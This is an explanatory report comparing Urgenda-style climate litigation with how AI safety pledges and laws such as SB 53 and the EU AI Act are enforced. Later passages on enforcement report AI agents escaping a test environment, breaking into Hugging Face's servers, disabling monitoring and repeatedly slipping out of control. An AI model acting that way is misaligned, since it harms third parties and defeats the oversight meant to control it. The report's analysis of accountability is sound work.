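| Year | Emissions (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Reduction since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 226.6 | – |
| 2015 | 199.3 | 12.1% |
| 2019 | 184.7 | 18.5% |
| 2020 | 167.8 | 25.9% |
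| 2021 | 170.8 | 24.6% |
| 2022 | 155.9 | 31.2% |
| 2023 | 146.1 | 35.5% |
| 2025 | 145.6 | 35.8% |

The Netherlands met the target in 2020, when its emissions fell by 9 per cent. The pandemic kept people at home, which cut transport emissions by 15 per cent, and unusually cheap gas replaced coal in power stations. Emissions rose again in 2021, and the country narrowly missed the 25 per cent reduction that the government had accepted as a minimum for later years too.

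The Netherlands then exceeded the court-ordered limit only in 2021, although International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* gives the impression that it stayed above it. In 2022 emissions were 32 per cent below their 1990 level, according to an estimate made at the time, mainly because the country burned less gas (NL Times' *Dutch greenhouse gas emissions down 9% in 2022 achieving court ordered target* (2023)). They have remained well below the limit since.

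Mayer tried to isolate the ruling's effect on Dutch emissions. The government took no measures to comply until 2019, four years after the first judgment. Its main step was to close the Hemweg coal plant in Amsterdam at the end of that year, five years early. Mayer estimated that Hemweg had emitted 2.4 million tonnes in 2019. A similar plant that stayed open emitted roughly half as much in 2020 as the year before, because coal had become unprofitable. Hemweg's emissions would probably have fallen by half too, so closing it saved only about 1.2 million tonnes. Extra subsidies for renewable energy and a tax on imported waste had hardly any effect by 2020. Altogether the measures cut Dutch emissions that year by about 1.3 million tonnes, or 0.6 per cent of the 1990 level.

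This small amount may have decided whether the government complied. In the official figures Mayer used, Dutch emissions fell from 220.5 million tonnes in 1990 to 164.3 million in 2020, a cut of 25.5 per cent. Without the measures, 2020 emissions would have been about 165.6 million tonnes, a cut of 24.9 per cent. The uncertainty in the figures is larger than this difference, but they suggest that the government did just enough, with a great deal of luck, to satisfy the court.

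Mayer argues that the ruling may have raised global emissions slightly, by about 0.3 million tonnes over ten years. Power stations in neighbouring countries replaced some of the lost electricity, and British waste that Dutch plants would have burned went to landfill, where it gives off methane. Without the waste tax, the other measures would have reduced global emissions by about 2.5 million tonnes, so the increase reflects one badly chosen tax more than the effect of court orders in general.

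The calculation also leaves out indirect effects. The Netherlands passed its climate law in 2019, and International IDEA believes the case increased the pressure to act, though work on the law had begun before the final ruling. Mayer sees no clear connection, since many rich countries passed similar laws at the time. The share of Dutch people who called climate change a very serious problem rose by 19 percentage points after the first judgment, compared with 8 points in the EU as a whole. But in 2021 the Dutch were more likely than other Europeans to say their government was doing enough or too much, perhaps because they thought the court had dealt with the problem.

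### Amended laws and reluctant governments

Other rulings are harder to assess because they changed laws or plans instead of setting an emission limit. Ireland amended its climate law in 2021 to require a 51 per cent cut in emissions from 2018 levels by 2030. The parties forming the new government had agreed on roughly that cut in June 2020, a month before the Supreme Court ruled, so the judgment can't have been the original reason for the target. It may have made the law's requirements for plans stricter. In Brazil, the government began releasing money from the climate fund after the parties sued but before they won, and the fund grew substantially only under the next president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

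Governments can also resist court rulings. In declarations passed in June 2024, both chambers of the Swiss parliament criticised the European judges for activism and said Switzerland was already doing enough. The committee of governments that supervises the court's judgments cannot impose a carbon budget on a member state. Dutch officials have also been slow to carry out court orders on nitrogen pollution and aircraft noise, according to Verfassungsblog.

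Setzer and Higham found 215 climate cases filed against governments since 2015 that had reached a country's highest court. They consider more than half of the outcomes good for climate action, but warn that such judgments don't automatically change policy. One of their examples is South Korea, where the Constitutional Court ruled in August 2024 that the climate law was inadequate because it set no targets for 2031 to 2049. Carrying out such a ruling takes political will, and campaigners may have to go back to court.

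A domestic group that wins in court often has to campaign again to get the government to comply. The group is in a better position than before, because the government now has to explain why it is ignoring a court ruling as well as a climate target.

### Should judges decide how much to cut?

Cutting emissions affects taxes, jobs and the price of heating, and voters can remove a government that gets the balance wrong, but not a judge who does. For this reason, an American appeals court held in 2020 that it lacked the constitutional power to order a national climate plan. Mayer lists courts in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India that also declined to set targets, some for the same reason.

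The Supreme Court of the Netherlands replied that politicians choose policy but must stay within the law. Under the Dutch constitution, judges must apply the human rights convention, even against the government. The judges could not order parliament to pass a law with particular contents, but they could order the state to reach a result and let it choose the means.

This is a good answer to the claim that courts should stay out of climate policy altogether, because Dutch governments and parliaments accepted the convention and gave judges the job of applying it. It is less convincing as a defence of the 25 per cent figure. Governments had discussed the range it came from at length and chosen not to bind themselves to it, as the judges acknowledged, so the court enforced something close to a commitment that politicians had declined to make.

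Mayer also objects that judges lack the time and expertise to design climate policy, and that an order with a near deadline can lead to hasty measures such as the waste tax. But the district court gave the state five and a half years, and the state caused much of the hurry itself by letting most of that time pass before it acted.

Courts that demand a plan or an explanation largely avoid both objections. The German, Irish and British judges left the level of ambition to politicians but required them to show how their plans and targets fitted together. But a government can comply with such rulings on paper alone. The Bonaire order requires the state to set adequate targets but does not define "adequate", and according to Verfassungsblog, it may give too little guidance to the judges who may have to check compliance. Those judges could not impose a figure either, because the court dismissed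 Greenpeace's request for specific cuts.

Courts still rarely set emissions targets for governments. Mayer wrote in 2022 that no court outside the Netherlands had followed *Urgenda* in doing so. In November 2023, an appeal court in Brussels ordered the Belgian federal government and two of the country's three regions to cut emissions by at least 55 per cent by 2030.

Climate cases can also lead politicians to restrict access to the courts. Verfassungsblog describes attempts in the Dutch parliament to limit lawsuits by interest groups, partly in response to *Urgenda*. Supporters of such limits can point out that nobody elected these groups. Völkerrechtsblog quotes two legal scholars who call them "self-appointed watchdogs" but think they can help hold governments to their environmental commitments. If parliament took away the groups' standing, the European Convention on Human Rights would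 still bind the state but would be much harder to use in a climate case.

### Will governments promise less?

*Urgenda* also gave governments a reason to be careful at summits. The judges used the Dutch state's support for the 25 to 40 per cent range at UN conferences, and its own earlier target of 30 per cent, as evidence against it. The state might have avoided creating either piece of evidence. A cautious legal adviser could advise a minister to endorse no numbers, or to add enough qualifications to make them useless in court. UN climate conferences usually decide by consensus, so a few nervous governments could weaken the text for everyone. Mayer suggests that the case may have interfered with international negotiations in this way.

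It is plausible that negotiators leave out numerical targets for fear of lawsuits, but this is difficult to test because the omitted numbers never appear in the record. The Netherlands, which had more reason for caution than any other country, raised its 2030 emissions reduction target from 49 to 55 per cent in 2023. It did so to align its law with the EU's, and it kept the new target non-binding.

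Promising less also gives governments less protection in court than it used to. In the Bonaire case, the court counted the lack of a binding target against the government, along with its failure to explain why its plans were fair. The International Court of Justice's opinion makes it legally risky to set a deliberately easy target. A government can still avoid specific numbers in summit declarations, but a party to the Paris Agreement has to set a national target and be ready to defend it.

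## What existing AI commitments give domestic actors to enforce

The Paris Agreement obliges governments to set emissions targets and defend them, but no agreement on AI safety imposes a similar duty. Since 2023 governments and companies have issued declarations, mostly about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). These commitments are all non-binding except for one treaty, which has not yet taken effect.

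Some of the most specific promises come from companies. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have signed commitments at intergovernmental meetings, and the host governments have announced them. If a developer breaks its promise, the host government has not broken its own, so citizens have a complaint only against the company. Dai's electoral leverage doesn't work there, because voters can't remove a chief executive. Customers, employees and investors have some influence, but anyone else usually needs a national law that turns the company's promise into a legal duty.

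The table compares the main instruments by who made the promise, whether it is specific enough to break, whether anyone must report on it, whether outsiders can demand anything under it, and whether national law includes it.

| Instrument | Who promised | Specific enough to break? | Must anyone report? | Can an outsider demand anything? | In national law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 29 countries and the EU | Hardly | No | No | No |
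| Hiroshima Process, 2023 | Companies that take part | Hardly | No, but they can answer an OECD questionnaire | No | Not directly |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Partly | Yes, by publishing a framework | No | Similar duties in the EU, California and New York |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify, so far only the EU | Partly | Yes, within two years | Yes, once in force | In the EU, through the AI Act |
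| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | UN members collectively | No | Only the panel, on the science | No | No |
| US-China statements, 2026 | Two governments | No | No | No | No |
| Paris Call, 2026 | States and companies | A few parts | Yes, but with no deadline | No | No |

### What governments have promised

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) came out of a meeting in England in November 2023. The 28 countries there, including China and the United States, joined the European Union in warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from advanced AI. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and encouraged developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency". New Zealand joined them a year later. The declaration contains little that a campaigner could quote to accuse a government of breaking it. Almost the only statement with a date is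 that the countries looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they met in Seoul that year.

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation. Governments also "set the ambition" of developing proposals on severe risks, according to the British announcement *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but a government can keep an ambition for years without acting on it.

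In September 2026, 22 leaders went further in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement on the Finnish president's website. They called on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and on UN members to consider a new international institution. Only a law can make testing mandatory for every company, and none of the leaders promised to propose one. Still, opposition politicians in Norway, Germany or Canada can quote the word "mandatory" against a leader who later resists such a law.

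In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises the evidence on AI each year without prescribing policy, and a global dialogue where governments discuss AI. Neither body hears complaints or checks whether anyone has kept a promise. The panel's findings could still help litigants if governments endorsed them, as a UN climate report helped Urgenda.

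The United States and China have put very little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. When Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. A senator could question Bessent about it but would have no agreed text to compare with what the Pentagon does.

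### What companies have promised

The companies' promises at Seoul were more concrete than the governments'. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

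A company that published nothing by the summit clearly broke its promise to publish. The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is much harder to break, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. If a company sets its threshold at "significant help" to someone building a biological weapon, it also runs the tests and decides what counts as significant. It can revise its approach if it publishes the reasons, and withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do disproportionate harm. It has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to check its compliance.

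Critics can use one sentence in the Seoul text, under which it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached. A company whose threshold is too vague to test therefore falls short of the commitments even before it releases a dangerous model. Otherwise, the arrangement resembles a pledge-and-review system that lacks a review stage.

In 2023 the G7, a group of large democracies, began the Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct with 11 actions for AI developers, such as testing models for risks and publishing their limitations. The G7 governments called on companies to follow the code but did not promise to require it. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

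The OECD does not verify these answers, and its questionnaire has no equivalent of the shadow reports that campaign groups send to the torture committee. Ma's results on labour rights suggest that such self-reporting does little to change practice. The answers may still help journalists compare companies. A false answer might also break national laws against deceiving consumers, though those laws apply to any misleading claim a company makes to its customers, with or without the Hiroshima Process.

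### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 contains promises by states and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies and says that others can still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine states, and omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Only the Dutch version includes "verification" among the urgent priorities. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

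Developers promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company that lets nobody test its models can say that testing was not appropriate. The promise to install shutdown mechanisms for models is firmer, since it covers training and internal use as well as public release. A company without one would be breaking its promise, but no outsider has a right to inspect the company.

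The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This commitment has no effect where no authority has done so. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. It also contains no deadlines.

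Its most useful commitment for holding governments to account concerns whistleblowers. Policymakers committed to offer secure, confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A Canadian or Dutch member of parliament can ask a minister whether the channel exists. If it doesn't, the minister cannot answer that a channel was inappropriate, but can say that one is on the way, because the commitment has no deadline.

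### The Council of Europe convention

One treaty would give individuals a right to complain. The Council of Europe (2024), the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

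Parties must then let affected people complain to a competent authority and give them enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially influenced. But they have to provide remedies only where their other international obligations already require it. They must also set up independent oversight with adequate powers, and report to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the convention creates no court.

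The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also does not generally cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model without coming under the convention until it tested or used the model.

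Each party also chooses whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose direct application when it signed, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its existing AI Act, so its ratification probably adds little to what people in the EU could already demand.

Lawyers may be able to cite the convention in the European Court of Human Rights as evidence of common ground among states, even before it takes effect. The convention mainly concerns whether AI violates people's rights, so it will be more useful to someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm than to someone who fears that developers will lose control of their models.

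### Three laws with penalties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must adopt a safety framework much like the one in the Seoul commitments. They must also have outside experts evaluate a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way.

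California's SB 53 (2025) is linked more directly to voluntary promises. Large developers must publish a framework, and the penalty clause, as given in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, covers a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Because the law holds each company to its own promise, the legislature did not have to decide how dangerous a model may be. New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish safety plans and to report a safety incident within 72 hours of identifying it.

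| Law | Who can complain or sue | Maximum penalty | Delays and challenges by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone can complain to a national authority, but only the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | For those developers, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026; models from before August 2025 have until August 2027; Commission proposed delaying separate rules on high-risk uses |
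| SB 53 | Attorney general; whistleblowers can sue over retaliation | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; federal order tells agencies to challenge state AI laws |
| RAISE Act | Attorney general and a new state office; no private lawsuits | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts in January 2027, after amendments that weakened it; same federal order |

European fines can be much larger than Californian ones. A developer with a yearly turnover of 30 billion euros could face a European fine of up to 900 million euros, or 3 per cent of turnover. For a developer with a turnover of 30 billion dollars, the largest Californian penalty for a single violation would be about 0.003 per cent of turnover and would hurt mainly through bad publicity.

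Both American laws began as tougher bills. SB 53's maximum penalty was originally $10 million, according to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators also exempted companies' false statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. New York's earlier version allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it required safety plans before a model's release, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

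None of the three laws lets a campaign group sue a frontier developer to enforce its safety framework, the way Urgenda sued the Dutch state. The AI Act comes closest, because consumer organisations can bring collective lawsuits over breaches that harm consumers. But only companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model have an express right to complain about its developer to the Commission's AI Office. In 2025 the Commission also dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages.

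Campaigners in California can read a company's framework but not the documents most likely to show that the company broke it. Under SB 53, the public cannot use records requests to obtain incident reports, companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, or employees' reports, according to CalMatters' summary of the bill. Members of the public can report incidents to the state's emergency office, which must start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027. Officials therefore get much more information than voters or campaign groups do.

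Employees know more, and SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliates. They can recover their legal fees, but courts can otherwise only issue injunctions, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Under this law, an engineer who loses a well-paid job for reporting a danger might get the job back but no compensation.

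President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 threatens both state laws by directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. New York's law already allows the state office to accept federal rules in place of its own standards for reporting incidents (Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*).

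It is hard to say how much of this legislation the international commitments caused. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, long before the Bletchley summit, and Anthropic published a framework with risk thresholds eight months before the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments may have helped by spreading such frameworks to companies that had none. California could then require what most of the largest developers had already promised to do.

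### How to write a pledge that someone can enforce

"Where appropriate" lets a company off because nobody has to say when testing is appropriate. An invented alternative shows how little text it would take to change this:

> At least 30 days before releasing a frontier model, the company will give a national AI safety institute access to test it. Within 30 days of release, it will publish a summary of the results, or its reasons for not allowing the tests. By the end of 2027, each government will introduce a bill that lets any resident ask a regulator to rule on a suspected breach.

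This version specifies who must act and by when, and outsiders can see whether the company has published anything. A company can still refuse testing, but it must give reasons that critics can examine, much as a British minister must when rejecting the Climate Change Committee's advice on a carbon budget. The last sentence gives legislators something to demand from their own government as well as from the company.

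Definitions also matter, because a company can hardly break a promise to report AI incidents if it decides for itself what counts as one. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

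Governments could also repeat the same minimum standard at every summit, since repetition helped turn a non-binding figure into a court order in *Urgenda*. If successive declarations all said, without qualification, that outsiders must test frontier models before release, a court might one day treat such testing as the least a careful government should require.

### Reasons to keep a pledge vague

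Negotiators have good reason to expect vaguer texts to attract more signatures. China and the United States both joined the Bletchley Declaration, but neither had signed the somewhat more specific Paris Call by the day after the meeting. These two cases are weak evidence, especially since the American government changed between them. Goldstein and Martin's warning about trade also applies, because a developer that knows exactly what a rule will cost has more reason to fight it.

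AI also changes faster than most things governments regulate. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model may not cover a smaller model built two years later that is just as dangerous. Companies that face fines for breaking their own frameworks, as in California, may respond by writing looser ones. A vague promise can become more precise over time, as the torture committee's recommendations have shown. The Council of Europe convention allows for this by letting its parties make recommendations on how to interpret it.

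These are good reasons to be flexible about which tests to run and how much risk to accept, but much weaker reasons to leave out a deadline, a duty to publish or the name of the body that checks, because those don't become outdated when models improve. AI companies could set their own thresholds, as governments set their own climate targets, but publish them and report test results on a common timetable.

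Another option is to make precise commitments on only a few issues. At the same Security Council meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Few governments would lose anything by accepting such a ban, so Downs and colleagues would probably call it shallow. It would still give legislators a clear rule to write into national law.

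## Who could enforce AI safety commitments at home

Even a commitment with a deadline and a duty to publish needs someone to enforce it. An effective enforcer gains when companies and governments keep their promises, can see a breach, and has leverage over whoever made the promise. Legal standing also helps, because it lets the group go to court itself. The table applies these four tests to each group. No study has compared AI constituencies in this way, so the answers are inferences from what each group had done by December 2026, mostly in the United States and Britain.

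| Group | Gains from compliance? | Can see a breach? | Leverage | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign groups | Yes | Only in what companies publish | Publicity | Doubtful, with a test case in California |
| Legislators | If their voters care | When someone tells them | Laws, hearings, publicity | Usually none |
| State attorneys general | Politically | Partly, through subpoenas | Penalties and court orders | Yes |
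| Employees | Mixed, since many own shares | Better than anyone else | Resigning or speaking out | In California, over retaliation |
| Voters | Yes, but each gains little | Seldom | Elections | Usually none |
| Companies that AI systems attack | Yes | Yes, if they notice the attack | Lawsuits, publicity | Yes, for their own losses |
| Evaluators and insurers | If the law requires testing or cover | Evaluators can, if let in | Little so far | Mostly under their own contracts |
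| Shareholders | Mixed | Only what the company discloses | Weak where founders hold control | For misleading statements, and a few other claims |

State attorneys general come closest to passing all four tests.

### How well companies have kept their promises

The most systematic scorecard covers pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, before or soon after the Seoul summit. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had let outsiders attack its models to find flaws. They looked for evidence in material that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

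The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance, so it doesn't establish that a company broke its pledge. A company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed what companies did, since a company might have tested its models anyway.

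By March 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies. The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that monitors AI developers, graded the policies in a tracker that appeared after the February deadline, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that the group found companies had fallen short but credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

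All of these scorecards are based on documents. About a year and a half after the period in which OpenAI got the highest score for keeping its White House pledges, its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. A campaign group that can read only what developers publish could not have predicted this.

### Accusations under California's law

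Campaigners can at least compare a company's published rules with its published results. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that holds developers to their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group saw no sign of them for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

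The next accusation relied on clearer wording. In May, OpenAI published a framework saying it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the company then released several models without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to assessments under an older framework, which doesn't cover loss of control.

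Anyone can check whether the tiers are there, but the fine may be too small to make a company wait for them. A developer with yearly revenue of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day. If waiting a day to finish an assessment cost it 2 per cent of that day's revenue, it would lose more than the maximum fine for a single violation.

### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest attempt to enforce the Seoul commitments themselves came from British politicians. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. A short report followed 22 days later and a fuller one on 28 April, but neither named the outsiders who had tested the model. At Seoul, Google had promised public transparency, including about how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders were involved. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Google had also promised the White House that it would produce reports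 on all major new models.

On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter accusing Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust". *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories. The letter asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to say who had tested each model and when. PauseAI UK's volunteers had emailed their representatives to ask them to sign.

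Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks". It also told TIME that Britain's AI Security Institute and three private firms had tested the model. But the institute had received the model only after its release. Google had not answered when reporters asked earlier about government testing, so the letter seems to have prompted it to disclose the institute's involvement.

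It is less clear that the letter changed how Google releases models. Only 14 of the listed signatories sat in the 650-member House of Commons. The rest were peers, bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time of the letter, had said before the 2024 election that a Labour government would require companies to share their safety tests, but the government had since delayed its plans for a law.

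Google's main excuse had been that the release was "experimental", although the company had by then offered the model to all its free users. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, noted that OpenAI similarly declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Neither company rejected the commitment, but both used its undefined terms to argue that it did not yet apply.

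### Lawsuits under older laws

American attorneys general have more power than British backbenchers, and they have mostly used laws that predate AI. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, apparently the first state to sue the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). By November at least eight states were suing over harm ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and vulnerable adults. These cases have identifiable victims, which makes them easier to bring than a case about a catastrophe that has not happened.

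California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further on 16 November by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from its risky practices, and those profits could be far larger than an SB 53 fine (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

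If Bonta wins, a voluntary safety promise will be easier to enforce in California, because breaking it could count as deceiving the public. An international pledge could then be enforced there even though no treaty or statute mentions it, provided the company had repeated it to customers.

Even prosecutors have trouble finding out what happens inside an AI developer. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered subpoenas with little beyond public material and redacted messages. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office is hiring AI specialists, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The office may also have other leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California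 attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report, describes a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when it restructured in 2025, which required an internal committee to review each model's safety.

Four nonprofits had sued four days before Bonta, asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. SB 53 gives such groups no right to sue, so they too used the unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so their claim to standing is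 plausible. The remedy looks much harder to get. The Dutch judges in *Urgenda* could order a 25 per cent cut in emissions because governments had endorsed cuts in that range, but no government has endorsed a freeze on new models.

Both lawsuits draw on developers' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Bonta cites OpenAI's reports that its agents had disabled monitoring. Lawyers at these companies may now advise them to publish less, just as *Urgenda* gave climate negotiators a reason to avoid numbers. A duty to disclose would reduce that danger, because a company could not avoid trouble by keeping quiet.

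### Employees, customers, insurers and shareholders

Employees know the most about what a developer actually does. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public without retaliation. Employees also have leverage, because a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. But they don't always use it for safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Many of them were about to sell shares at a high price, and others may have trusted Altman more than the board.

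Companies that AI systems attack have a more straightforward interest in enforcement. OpenAI says it learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. The victim noticed the breach first, as happens in trade disputes. Business customers could also write testing requirements into their contracts, although a customer who depends on one developer's model may not feel able to insist on them.

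Firms that test models have an obvious interest in compulsory testing, but for now they depend on developers for access, and a firm that publicly accuses a developer may not get to test its next model. Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more, but so far some have preferred to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, offered them wording from January 2026 that excludes claims over generative AI. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund. Insurers will have much more influence if the law requires developers to carry insurance, because a developer without a policy would then have to stop.

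Shareholders have money at stake but often little control. According to an October 2026 article in Fortune, Anthropic's filing to go public sets out a structure in which a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. This may help the founders and trustees put safety before profit if they want to, but outside investors can't make them do so.

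Those investors could still sue if a prospectus misled them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders can sue over this duty if they hold at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if it is listed, at least $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law gives directors wide discretion, so such a suit would probably succeed only after an obvious failure.

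### Voters and the industry's political money

American AI developers and their investors put a lot of money into super PACs for the 2026 elections, on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Super PACs are political committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the network also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state rules.

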